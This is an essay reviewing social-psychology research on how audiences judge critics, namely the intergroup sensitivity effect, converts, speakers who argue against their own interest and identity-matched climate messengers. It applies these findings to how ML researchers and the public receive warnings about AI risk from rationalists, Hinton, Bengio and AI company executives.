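Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002) named the effect in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, which reports three experiments. In the first, Australians read a script of someone making either negative or positive comments about Australia, and were told that the speaker was either Australian or from another country. They tolerated criticism surprisingly well from an Australian but reacted defensively when it came from a foreigner. University students responded the same way to criticism of students. From the third experiment, the researchers concluded that the effect occurs because people see insiders' criticisms as more legitimate and more constructive.

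In a later study by Hornsey, described in the University of Queensland press release *It’s ok if we say it, but no-one else can* (2004), Australians read an interview in which the speaker called Australians uncultured, intolerant of Asians and racist towards Aboriginal people. Half strongly disagreed when they thought the speaker was English, but only 5% did when they thought the speaker was Australian. If opinions followed a bell curve, that would be a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations, twice what psychologists call large.

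Later experiments found a much smaller difference in agreement. In *Motivated Collective Defensiveness*, Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre gave 118 students at the University of Wyoming a comment complaining that students there lacked culture and diversity. Half thought a fellow student had written it, and half thought a student at a rival university in Colorado had. They had five minutes to write a reply and solve as many anagrams as they could. On average, students answering the outsider wrote for 129 seconds and solved 3.7 anagrams, while those answering the insider wrote for 90 seconds and solved 5.2. About 21% of those answering the outsider attacked the commenter, compared with 3% of those answering the insider. But the two groups disagreed with the comment itself to the same extent.

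Thürmer and colleagues ran four more experiments and pooled the results. Commenters from outside the group received more personal attacks than insiders, a difference of 0.50 standard deviations, and more disagreement with their comments, a difference of 0.22. One experiment also asked European students about the motives behind a comment that called Europeans arrogant and old-fashioned. They judged the motives far less constructive when the commenter was American than when the commenter was European, a difference of 1.38. Group membership therefore affected what people thought of the critic's intentions much more than what they thought of the criticism. However, the participants were all students, and the coders sorted agreement into only three levels, which could hide small differences.

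People will also pay to act on this hostility. *Beyond motivated reasoning* reports five experiments with 787 participants, who gave up money to punish critical comments from an out-group and turned down offers from its members in a bargaining game.

### Whether the critic seems to care about the group

Criticism can both damage a group's image and help it improve, so listeners have to guess why the critic is speaking. The review *Why being right is not enough* (2011) lists the critic's perceived motives and agenda as one of three things people weigh. The usual explanation is that listeners who know nothing else about a critic infer motive from membership, assuming that a member wants the group to do better and an outsider wants to hurt it.

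If this is right, members who do not seem to care about the group should lose their advantage. *A Further Examination of the Intergroup Sensitivity Effect* (Tan, 2016) reviews experiments in which newcomers and insiders who identified only weakly with the group met as much defensiveness as outsiders. *Responses to Within-Group Criticism* (Tarrant and Campbell, 2007) found that people were more negative about a critic from their own group if that person had previously broken its norms. These experiments are better evidence than the ratings of constructiveness, because people may call a comment destructive just because they dislike it.

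People can be suspicious of an outsider's criticism even when they don't dislike the outsider's group. *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups* (2023) reports two American studies in which the effect did not depend on how participants felt about the out-group. Stigma, by contrast, should have less effect when people have nothing against the speaker's group.

Knowing the group well doesn't seem to help outsiders either. In Hornsey and Imani's 2004 experiments, foreign critics who had lived and worked in Australia for several years aroused as much defensiveness as those who had never been there. Experience mattered only for insiders, who lost some goodwill if they were inexperienced. In *Shooting the messenger*, Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor (2013) compared four accounts of how argument quality might change the effect, and found that people rejected critical outsiders whether their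 arguments were good or bad.

These results suggest that Yudkowsky's long interest in AI would not reassure an ML researcher who suspects his motives. An effective altruist who retrains in machine learning might not fare much better at first, because her colleagues could still see her as a newcomer. The comparison with Australia has limits, because publishing good ML research eventually makes someone a member of the field, while working in Australia doesn't make a foreigner Australian. Argument quality also matters more in a technical dispute, where readers can check a proof or rerun an experiment, than in a dispute over whether a nation is uncultured.

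### Remedies that researchers tested

Tan describes experiments in which outsiders aroused less defensiveness when they said "we" instead of "they", appealing to a broader group that included both them and their audience. *Sugaring the pill* (Hornsey, Robson and colleagues, 2008) tested three other techniques. Outsiders who admitted that their own group had similar faults met less resistance. Praising the audience first helped both insiders and outsiders, so the gap in resistance between them remained. Saying that the criticism applied to only part of the group made no difference. In other researchers' tests of criticism between racial groups in the United States, praise narrowed the gap but admitting similar faults did not.

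Rösler et al. (2021) suggest that outsiders meet less defensiveness when they criticise a group's competence than when they criticise its morals. If so, an outsider who tells ML researchers that their model tests miss certain failures would meet less resistance than one who calls them reckless.

Thürmer and colleagues tried to remove the need for defence. Before reading the comment, some Wyoming students wrote about why a value such as the work ethic was important to students at their university. In one experiment, unlike the other students, they spent no longer answering the outsider than the insider. The next experiment did not reliably replicate this, although the pooled results favoured it. In both experiments, they still attacked the outsider more than the insider and agreed with the outsider less.

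An effective altruist addressing ML researchers could honestly criticize her own movement. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017, so she could admit that the movement helped fund the AI race she now condemns.

Criticism from outsiders may also influence people even when it is badly received. Rabinovich and Morton reported in 2015 that outsiders did more than insiders to change people's intentions to protect the environment, especially when the outsiders blamed the group's own values. The proposed reason is that people who care about their group want to repair its image. The direction of this effect is unsettled, though. Thürmer and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Brander and Hornsey in which people were less willing to act on criticism from outsiders, and the researchers who tested praise between racial groups found no difference in willingness to act.

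### Bystanders who react in the same way

Sutton, Elder and Douglas (2006) found that British readers also preferred criticism of Australia when it came from Australians. These readers had no Australian identity to defend, so they may have thought it rude to criticise other people's groups.

In *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, Thürmer and McCrea (2021) compared the two explanations in a large preregistered experiment, because most of the classic studies had too few participants. They expected only people who identified strongly with the criticised group to make an effort to respond to the criticism. Instead, the effect was larger among bystanders than among members of the criticised group, both in what people said and in what they did. Participants were also more sensitive to criticism of another group than to criticism of their own. These results favour the explanation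 based on manners.

If the result holds for AI, legislators and voters who belong to neither camp might also think worse of a rationalist who criticises ML researchers than of an ML researcher who does so. However, a foreigner who calls Australians uncultured isn't harmed by their lack of culture, whereas rationalists believe that ML researchers are endangering everyone. A bystander who shares that belief would probably accept that rationalists have a right to complain, as people do with residents who live beside a chemical plant.

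### The black sheep effect

Groups can also judge their own deviant members more harshly than equally deviant outsiders, a tendency called the black sheep effect. Marques, Yzerbyt and Leyens described it in 1988 after finding that Belgian students rated unlikeable Belgians below unlikeable North Africans. Tang, Shepherd and Kay (2023), in *Morality's role in the Black Sheep Effect*, attribute it to worries about the group's cohesion when a member acts immorally. According to *Redefining Loyalty* (2026), people who identify strongly with a group often react more harshly to its deviants, because deviants threaten its image and unity.

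An ML researcher who warns of catastrophe might therefore look like a reformer or a traitor. *When group members dissent* (Reiman and Killoran, 2022) tested both effects together in two preregistered studies with 637 and 647 participants. American supporters of the two main parties read about "Robert C.", a Democrat or Republican who criticised one of the two parties. In the second study, he insulted the party instead.

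Both effects appeared. For a Democratic reader, they put the three relevant cases in this order:

| Robert C.'s party | Party he criticises | Democratic reader's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | Democrats | Most negative |
| Democrat | Democrats | Less negative |
| Republican | Republicans | Least negative |

Comparing the first two rows shows the intergroup sensitivity effect, and comparing the last two shows the black sheep effect. Members who criticise their own group are penalised for it, but less than outsiders who say the same thing. The black sheep result is less certain, because a Democratic reader probably agrees with criticism of Republicans. She may like the Republican who voices it because of what he says, without judging her own party's critics by a harsher standard.

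If this pattern holds, Yudkowsky's criticism of ML would annoy ML researchers more than Bengio's would, and they would hardly mind a rationalist criticising rationalists.

Bengio's advantage could still disappear in some settings. Tan cites experiments in which insiders aroused more hostility when they criticised the group in front of outsiders or during a conflict with another group. Adelman and Dasgupta's *Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism* reports three experiments in which people stopped favouring insiders when they felt their group was under threat, much as Crano's leniency contract stops applying when dissent endangers the group. Hinton and Bengio have given many of their warnings to newspapers and legislators during a fight over regulation. Some colleagues will also reply to them in public. Tan describes research in which students reacted more negatively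 to a critic from their own group when they thought fellow students would see their answers.

### Answers to rationalists and effective altruists

Some ML researchers have answered the outsiders' arguments directly. In 2017 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability, was implausible, partly because a mind's abilities depend on its environment, so a better brain alone would not be enough. Yudkowsky wrote a long reply, and neither man needed to discuss the other's friends or motives.

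After ChatGPT made the subject widely known, some opponents of the warnings began criticizing the people who gave them. In 2023 LeCun compared "AI doomism" to an apocalyptic religion. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that year, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, that worry about AI risk had developed into a cult, and that people with salaries or grants for spreading alarm were probably acting out of self-interest. "Doomer" has since become a common name for anyone who thinks a catastrophe is likely. The word suggests that the warnings come from a gloomy temperament, and "cult" suggests that they come from loyalty to a leader, rather than from evidence.

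Members of the rationalist community have partly accepted the second charge. Yudkowsky argued in a 2007 essay that every cause tends to turn into a cult unless its supporters resist. Ozy Brennan, a writer from the community, described in *Asterisk* magazine in 2025 how several small groups on its edges had come to behave like cults, and tried to explain why. These groups are a reason for caution about the movement's social life, but they have little bearing on whether people can control advanced AI.

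The most developed attack on the outsiders' background came from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the movement they criticise. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they group together seven movements whose initials form the acronym, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. They argue that these movements descend partly from 20th-century eugenics and motivate both the race to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most kinds of mental work, and the warnings that it could kill everyone.

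James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already replied in 2023, when the term was in circulation, that this way of explaining events resembled a conspiracy theory and ignored deep political differences between the movements. Brennan also objected to grouping the movements together in 2024. They do disagree about AI. Some transhumanists want to build it as fast as possible, while Yudkowsky wants an international ban.

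Gebru and Torres's history is relevant to some questions, because a movement's values affect how it weighs people alive now against people who may live in the distant future, and so which harms it wants governments to deal with first. But the history cannot settle whether AI systems might escape control. Their paper also argues, independently of that history, that engineers cannot properly test a system built to do everything, and so should build systems for defined purposes. Yudkowsky's supporters could agree with much of that argument.

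At a White House briefing in March 2023, a reporter quoted Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth would die unless AI development stopped, and people in the room laughed. Two months later, reporters asked the same press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading companies had signed. She said the country had to reduce AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities. An insider advantage would explain the difference, but so would the wording, since Yudkowsky predicted that everyone would die and the statement asked governments to treat the risk as a priority. The administration had also met company leaders in the meantime.

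In 2024 the news site VentureBeat, citing anonymous sources, reported that staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology objected to the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to its new AI safety institute because of his links to effective altruism. Christiano is an ML researcher who helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback. His standing in the field did not stop the objections, though the government still appointed him.

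The accusations also spread to companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would favour it. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, angry that the company would not lift its limits on military use of its models, accused it of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism. That dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons and had little to do with extinction. Anthropic employs many ML researchers, so officials who suspect the outsiders' motives may also suspect any insiders they connect with them.

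### Rejecting the critic and rejecting the argument

These remarks show that some people attack the critics, but not that they do so because the critics are outsiders. A person who rejects an argument because of who made it should be more open to the same argument from somebody else. LeCun also rejects the warnings of Hinton and Bengio, so his comparison with religion is more likely a result of his disagreement than its cause. Gebru likewise criticised the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, although Bengio had signed it.

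LeCun treats people differently according to the motives he attributes to them. In October 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for their own benefit. He told the physicist Max Tegmark, who had organised the pause letter, that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research. He treated Tegmark, an outsider, as mistaken in the same way as Hinton and Bengio, two of the field's most honoured members, but suspected the executives of acting out of self-interest, although several of them are ML researchers. This fits Kelley's discounting principle better than it fits an explanation based on group membership.

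If outsiders lose influence because of their group, the loss should be greatest among ML researchers with no settled opinion, who rarely write about the subject. Prominent opponents are the wrong people to study because they had made up their minds long before labels like "doomer" became popular. Thürmer and colleagues' results suggest that undecided researchers would think much worse of a rationalist's motives but only slightly worse of his argument. They might call him a doomer and still accept his point that it is hard to check what a model has learned.

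### Whether machine learning is a strong enough identity

Nationality and religion matter more to most people than their field of research, so an effect found among Australians might not apply to ML researchers. But Tan found it even between groups she created in the laboratory by telling people that they tended to overestimate or underestimate the number of dots on a screen. So a weak identity is enough for people to rate an outsider's criticism lower, though it may not make them spend effort on defence. In two of Thürmer and colleagues' experiments, the outsider's comment disrupted work mainly among students who cared about their university, but a third experiment showed no such pattern.

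In Tan's main experiments, the sharpness of the boundary between groups mattered only to people who had been made to feel excluded or powerless. Those who felt secure favoured the insider either way. Machine learning has blurred boundaries because it draws in physicists, statisticians and neuroscientists. This blurring might help a rationalist who reads and writes ML papers more with a doctoral student who feels shut out of the large laboratories than with a senior researcher inside one.

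Researchers also have to take an outsider's warning as criticism of themselves for it to meet this extra resistance. "This training method may produce systems that deceive their users" is a claim about a method, and an ML researcher can discuss it as she would any other technical problem. "You are building something that will kill our children" accuses her of a terrible wrong. If the experiments carry over, Yudkowsky should meet much more resistance than Bengio when making the accusation, but only slightly more when making the technical claim.

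Many researchers may identify more with their company or school of thought than with the field. An engineer at Meta could hear a warning from Anthropic's staff as criticism from a rival, even though they attend the same conferences.

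## Converts and speakers who warn against their own interest

A critic's group is one clue to her motives, and another is whether her interests and past would lead people to expect what she says. An engineer who calls her own firm's bridge unsafe may lose her job, while a rival firm that says the same may win a contract. Most people would believe the engineer more readily, even if they knew nobody at either firm.

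### How listeners explain a speaker's position

In 1978 the American psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken applied Kelley's idea of discounting to persuasion. Wood describes their experiment in her master's thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978). Participants read about a town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal, which might ruin its finances, or change it gradually, which might ruin the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor argued for the overhaul. Some participants learned that he once had ties to industry or to environmentalists. Others learned that he was speaking either to company workers or to environmentalists and people who made their living from tourism.

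A speaker's past can make listeners suspect knowledge bias, meaning that he believes what he says but has a one-sided view of the facts. His audience can make them suspect reporting bias, meaning that his interests or loyalties keep him from saying what he believes. Participants thought that a lawyer with environmentalist ties who took the environmentalist side was sincere but unreliable, and that a lawyer who took that side before environmentalists was insincere. Both lawyers were less persuasive than one whose past or audience gave him reason to say the opposite. When neither a speaker's past nor his audience explains what he says, listeners tend to conclude that the facts persuaded him.

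An ML researcher listening to Yudkowsky will probably suspect knowledge bias, since he has spent two decades among people who agree with him. She is more likely to suspect the head of an AI company of reporting bias. A speaker who gives up money or a job to warn people probably believes the warning but may still be wrong, so the sacrifice removes only the suspicion of reporting bias.

Wood then tested the theory on a subject people already had opinions about. She had 288 female students read two interviews with a student called Jim H. In the first he was for or against unlimited freedom of speech, and in the second he took the position opposite to the reader's own on restricting pornography on campus. A control group knew nothing about his views on free speech. When his position on pornography was unexpected given his view on free speech, readers thought he was less biased and more influenced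 by factual evidence.

The effect on readers' opinions was much weaker. The difference between the three conditions was only marginally significant, and neither the expected nor the unexpected message differed from the control. Wood writes in her results that readers moved further after the expected message, but she writes the opposite in her discussion, which her other findings support. A speaker who takes an unexpected position can evidently seem fair without changing many minds.

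Wood's readers also remembered fewer arguments from the unexpected speaker. They did not consider the issue important, and she suggests that they paid less attention to his reasons once they had decided he was unbiased. Eagly and Chaiken had found the opposite in 1975, when students heard about matters that affected them, such as the job market for graduates. A voter with little interest in AI may therefore accept Hinton's conclusion without taking in his argument. Researchers whose work is at stake will probably examine the argument, since Chaiken (1980) found that highly involved readers were persuaded by the number of arguments and not by the speaker's likability.

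### The criminal who wanted stricter courts

In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published the best-known experiment on arguing against one's interest. Participants read an interview in which either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor argued for giving the courts more power or less. The criminal had almost no influence when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. A textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly cites the experiment as evidence that people trust speakers who have nothing to gain.

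Presumably few participants saw the criminal as one of their own, so a speaker from a disreputable out-group can persuade people if his message goes against his interests. But a criminal may know better than most people whether lenient courts encourage crime, so some of his influence could have come from apparent expertise.

Speakers may gain more by surprising listeners than they lose by saying what listeners expect. Wood cites a 1968 study by Koeske and Crano in which a speaker with a predictable message lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker listeners had no expectations about. If that is typical, a professional campaigner against AI loses little when listeners expect the warning.

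The effect of a source's credibility may also partly fade over time, if people forget who made an argument but remember the argument itself. Hovland and Weiss (1951) studied this "sleeper effect". *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of research, reports that credible sources generally persuade people more, but that under some conditions credibility makes them less persuasive.

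### Experiments on converts

Converts differ from people who argue against their interests, because a convert may gain or lose by rejecting a belief she once held. In *The convert as a credible communicator*, Levine and Valle (1975) gave people a message against alcohol from either a former alcoholic or someone who had never drunk. Participants rated the former alcoholic and his message more favourably and thought the message more persuasive. Ratings were higher when he spoke in the first person, and when he had once drunk far more than the participants did rather than about as much.

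These are ratings of a speaker and a message, and people who call a message persuasive do not always change their minds. A former alcoholic also has experience of heavy drinking that a lifelong teetotaller lacks.

A 1973 experiment by Dutton is closer to the case of someone who resigns from an AI company. His "maverick" speakers had given up a comfortable position, apparently on principle. Listeners trusted them more than speakers who gave their organisation's official line, and changed their opinions more after hearing them. Reich and Tormala (2013) found that people who contradict their own earlier opinion become more persuasive if listeners attribute the change to new information or further thought, so a convert who seems to have changed sides for money should be no more persuasive for it.

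The most detailed test used a real convert. Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist, campaigned against genetically modified (GM) crops for years before announcing at a farming conference in 2013 that he had been wrong. Lyons, Hasell and colleagues (2019), in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, showed 727 American adults one of three videos cut from his speech:

- In the first, he gave only the case for GM crops.
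- In the second, which was about as long, he listed his old beliefs, called them myths and gave the same case.
- In the third, he also explained that he had noticed a contradiction between trusting scientists on climate change and ignoring them on GM crops.

Viewers of either conversion video rated his arguments about 0.28 points higher on a seven-point scale than viewers of the plain one, and higher ratings went with more favourable attitudes to GM crops. They did not find him more credible or think better of his motives. The longer explanation had no measurable extra effect. Lyons and colleagues concluded that conversion messages work because the arguments seem stronger, not because admitting a mistake is a costly signal of honesty.

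The conversion videos had a small total effect on attitudes, about 0.11 standard deviations for the short video and 0.17 for the long one. These figures are the sums of the paths in the study's statistical model. The effect did not depend on whether viewers considered themselves environmentalists, who might be expected to be especially receptive to Lynas. The benefit of conversion was therefore separate from any in-group advantage.

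Two features of the design weaken the conclusion about costly signals. All three videos introduced Lynas as the writer of two books on climate change, so his support for GM crops may have surprised viewers of every version. Also, 54% of those who saw the plain video believed he had changed his mind, compared with just over 90% for the other two. A fairer test would have included someone whose support was predictable, such as an employee of a seed company.

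The other weakness is that participants gave their own attitudes before they rated the arguments. People who already liked GM crops may have rated the arguments as strong for that reason alone. One of the ratings was whether an argument had helped them feel confident about GM crops, which is hard to separate from having a favourable attitude. Lyons and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one speaker, on a subject most Americans know little about.

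### What a surprising warning is worth

These experiments show how listeners react to a warning, but not how much it should change their minds. This can be calculated for an invented example, in which a town lies below a dam and the residents think there is a 10% chance that the dam has a serious fault. An engineer who works for the operator would lose her job if she raised the alarm. There is a 30% chance that she does so anyway if the dam has a serious fault, and a 2% chance if it does not. For a professional campaigner against dams, the chances of raising the alarm are 90% and 60%.

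In 1,000 such towns, 100 dams would have a serious fault and 900 would not.

| Speaker | Warnings about the 100 faulty dams | Warnings about the 900 sound dams | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who loses by warning | 30 | 18 | 30 of 48, or 62.5% |
| Professional campaigner | 90 | 540 | 90 of 630, or 14.3% |

The engineer's warning raises the residents' estimate from 10% to 62.5%, while the campaigner's raises it to only 14.3%. The estimates differ because the engineer is fifteen times as likely to speak when the fault is serious as when it is not, and the campaigner is only one and a half times as likely. This calculation doesn't require the residents to dislike the campaigner or believe she is lying, and it gives them no reason to ignore her evidence.

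Silence from the campaigner, however, would be more informative than silence from the engineer. If the engineer said nothing, the estimate would fall only to 7.4%, because she would usually keep quiet even about a serious fault. If the campaigner said nothing, it would fall to 2.7%, because someone who usually raises the alarm would be unlikely to keep quiet about a serious fault.

The 62.5% figure holds only if there is one engineer. Suppose the operator employs a hundred, who decide independently and with the same probabilities. Even if the dam is sound, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will raise the alarm, so hearing that someone had done so would raise the estimated probability of a serious fault only from 10% to 11.4%. The residents would learn much more from the number who spoke, which should be about 30 if the fault is serious and about 2 if the dam is sound.

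The figure of 0.02 also has to include false alarms from every other cause, such as honest mistakes, grudges and a wish for attention. If these raised it to 0.10, the engineer's warning would justify 25% confidence instead of 62.5%. People who disagree about whether to believe an AI insider largely disagree about how likely a false alarm is.

### Hinton and Bengio as converts

Hinton told journalists in 2023 that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He also said that part of him regretted his life's work. Bengio once expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but came to think it might take 5 to 20 years.

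Both men owe their fame to the technology they now warn about, so few people would have predicted the warnings from their interests. They also said they changed their minds because of new information, above all how capable recent language models had become. Reich and Tormala found this kind of explanation to be persuasive. Like Lynas's audience, their listeners heard the old view, the new one, and a reason for the change.

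Hinton and Bengio made real but limited personal sacrifices to warn about AI. Hinton was 75 when he left Google and Bengio was a university professor, so neither risked his livelihood. Hinton also kept his standing, and shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. Their doubt about their own life's work is probably more convincing evidence that they were sincere. They could still be sincerely mistaken, as LeCun thinks they are.

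A conversion also surprises people only once. In 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that develops safer AI, with about $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy. People now expect him to warn about AI, and he leads an organisation whose purpose depends on the danger. The fact that he is warning should therefore count as weaker evidence than it did in 2023, though his arguments may well be better.

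Listeners also cannot simply count the two men as separate witnesses. If their warnings were independent and each was as strong a piece of evidence as the engineer's, together they would raise a probability of 10% to about 96%. But the two men have worked in the same small field for decades and were reacting to the same new systems, so if one misjudged what those systems could do, the other could easily have made the same mistake.

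Yudkowsky is also a convert, since he set out to build superhuman AI before he decided it would be dangerous. Levine and Valle's results suggest that he would benefit from telling that story in the first person without playing down his earlier enthusiasm. His conversion probably helps him less than Hinton's helps Hinton, because most listeners know Yudkowsky only for his warnings. By the same reasoning, Émile Torres, who left the longtermist movement and became its critic, also deserves credit for an unexpected change of mind.

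### Employees who resign or sign letters

Resigning from an AI company can be expensive. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he believed refusing would cost him shares the *New York Times* valued at about $1.7 million. OpenAI said only later that it would not take back former employees' shares. NDTV reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, before his shares vested, and warned that AI could kill everyone.

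Sacrifices like these are strong evidence against reporting bias but weak evidence against knowledge bias. Kokotajlo already belonged to the rationalist community when he joined OpenAI, so his worry was predictable, even if his finances gave no reason to expect him to act on it. A resignation by someone who had joined with no interest in AI risk would be more informative, because listeners would have to ask what the person had seen inside the company.

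Some people who quit an AI company and criticise it give up less than they appear to. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken second place to products. Within weeks he was working for Anthropic. Criticising OpenAI did not end his career, so listeners should assume he gave up less by speaking out than someone who left the industry. The new job doesn't make his account false, though, and Anthropic was an obvious place to continue the same work.

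AI companies employ thousands of people, and journalists report the few who leave with a warning far more often than the many who leave for ordinary reasons. A few such warnings would be likely whether or not the danger was serious. But a small number of resignations is not reassuring either, because employees who share the worry may stay if they think they can do more good inside. An anonymous survey of all staff would be better evidence than public resignation posts.

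Letters come closer to such a count, but they include only people willing to sign. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. Six signed anonymously, which protected them but left readers unable to check who they were or what they stood to lose. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter by name, so readers could check this for them.

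How much weight an employee's signature deserves on an open letter such as *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) depends on what her employer wanted. If she publicly asks for slower development while her managers oppose it, she takes a risk, and her signature is evidence that she means it. If her chief executive also wants slower development, she may be signing to please him. Signatures from several rival companies are stronger evidence than the same number from one company, just as signatures from strangers are stronger evidence than those from one close community.

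### Warnings as marketing

The companies' own warnings are the most open to suspicion. An executive who says his product could overpower humanity is also saying that it is extremely powerful, which may attract investors and customers. He may also want rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's example of the American ban on alcohol, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because it was good for business. Andreessen sees AI executives who ask for regulation as the bootleggers.

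Yandle's comparison explains why a policy wins support, not whether it is right. Alcohol harmed people regardless of what the bootleggers earned. A commercial motive does make an executive's warning less informative, because an executive with something to sell might give it whether or not the danger is real. The same doubt does not apply to Hinton, or to an employee who gave up shares in the executive's company.

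Defenders of the executives point out that some of them were worried before they had anything to sell. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. This is a good answer to the charge that executives invented the danger as advertising. But it raises a different suspicion, because someone who already believed in the danger in 2015 was likely to see confirmation of it in later systems.

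The AI companies' record on regulation is mixed. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to require licences for the most powerful AI systems, but he also said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the EU's draft rules. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. After the legislature weakened the bill, Anthropic said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Companies that wanted regulation mainly to burden their rivals might have been keener on the bill, though it exempted small models. A sceptic could reply that the companies want only rules they have shaped.

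Polls about AI generally ask whom people trust, which leaves unclear what they think of speakers' motives. Someone may distrust an executive because she thinks he exaggerates the danger to sell his product, or because she thinks he hides how bad it is. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's experiment suggests it would be better to ask why people think he said what he did.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, is a useful test because its proposals would burden his company to very different degrees. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of development, and for international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. That commitment is the most informative part, because the evaluators could discover and report things that embarrass the company.

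The call for coordination is weaker evidence of his sincerity. Slowing down alone would lose Anthropic customers, while an industry-wide slowdown would hurt it much less and could protect its position against newcomers. Altman and Musk, who run competing companies, publicly agreed with him. They would have had reason to object if the plan favoured only Anthropic, but all three companies are established and could gain from rules that make it harder to catch up. A sincere executive might propose the same thing, since a company that slows down alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival.

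## Identity-matched messengers in climate communication

Campaigners on climate change often recruit speakers whom a sceptical audience will see as one of its own. They might ask a Republican politician to address Republicans, an evangelical Christian to address evangelicals, or a retired general to address people who admire the armed forces. Researchers have tested these identity-matched messengers on larger samples than most laboratory studies of dissent used. Climate warnings are also more like AI warnings than messages about abortion or student grants are, because they are scientific forecasts of danger.

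Climate campaigners need messengers who share their audience's identity because American opinion on climate follows party. In a Gallup poll of March 2018, 35% of Republicans and 89% of Democrats agreed that human activity causes global warming, according to The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018). The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Proven Principles of Effective Climate Change Communication* advises scientists to stress the identities they share with an audience, since many Americans who resent elites still identify with people like themselves. The Academy's *Frame Climate Change as an In-Group Issue* also recommends fitting the message to the group, and cites a 2013 study in which conservatives bought energy-efficient light bulbs less often when the bulbs carried an environmental message.

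Campaigns usually change the speaker and the words together. That is sensible for a campaigner, but a researcher who does the same cannot tell which change persuaded people.

### Experiments that changed only the speaker

The political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs, who wrote the Monkey Cage article, ran an online experiment with 1,338 Americans. Everyone read an article in which a Republican senator called climate science unsettled. One group read nothing more. The others also read a correction. Every correction cited the same United Nations report and ended with the same quotation about deferring to experts. The corrections differed only in whether the speakers were climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians.

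Republicans and independents moved furthest towards the science after a Republican corrected the senator. On whether climate change is serious, that correction moved them as much as 15% more than the scientists' correction did. Democrats also agreed with the science more after a Republican's correction than after a Democrat's, which shared party can't explain. In UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, Benegal and Scruggs suggest that Republicans who say such things surprise everybody and risk political harm. That advantage comes from speaking against one's interest and doesn't require a shared identity.

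Only about a fifth of the participants were Republicans, so an average of fewer than 70 Republicans read each version. Benegal and Scruggs also measured opinions only right after participants read the article.

Their pilot study of 970 people used politicians' real statements, so the wording varied along with the speaker. Republican participants rated their belief in climate change at 7.6 out of 10 after a correction from Republican politicians, 7.2 after one from the United Nations panel and 6.5 after one from Democratic politicians. Republican politicians outperformed Democratic ones by nearly half a standard deviation, but outperformed the panel by less than 0.2 standard deviations. Most of the apparent benefit of a matched speaker therefore depends on comparing that speaker with a rival instead of a neutral expert.

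Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, controlled the wording most tightly. In July 2018, they recruited 1,850 Americans online and gave them one of two short appeals to cut greenhouse gas emissions, one about floods, droughts and wildfires and the other about migration and war. Within each appeal, they changed only the stated source, which was Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military leaders, climate scientists or "some groups".

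The table gives the results for Republicans who read the environmental appeal. Each figure is the difference, in points, from Republicans who read the version by "some groups".

| Named source | Climate change threatens the environment (5-point scale) | Support for clean energy laws (7-point scale) | Scientists agree on the cause (7-point scale) | Human-caused climate change is a hoax (7-point scale) |
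|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican leaders | +0.50 | +0.51 | +0.60 | -0.16 |
| Climate scientists | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +0.43 |
| Military leaders | +0.17 | +0.16 | +0.02 | +0.54 |
| Democratic leaders | -0.10 | +0.07 | +0.04 | +0.60 |

Naming Republican leaders in a climate appeal raised Republicans' sense of the threat by about 0.37 standard deviations. Naming Democratic leaders did not make the appeal more effective, and it made Republicans more likely to call climate change a hoax.

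When the appeal about migration and war came from Republican leaders, Republicans were no more worried and no more willing to support new laws than after the anonymous version. But they believed less strongly that politics drives climate research, by almost a full point on a seven-point scale. Thürmer and colleagues similarly found that a critic's group affected people's view of the critic's motives far more than their view of the criticism.

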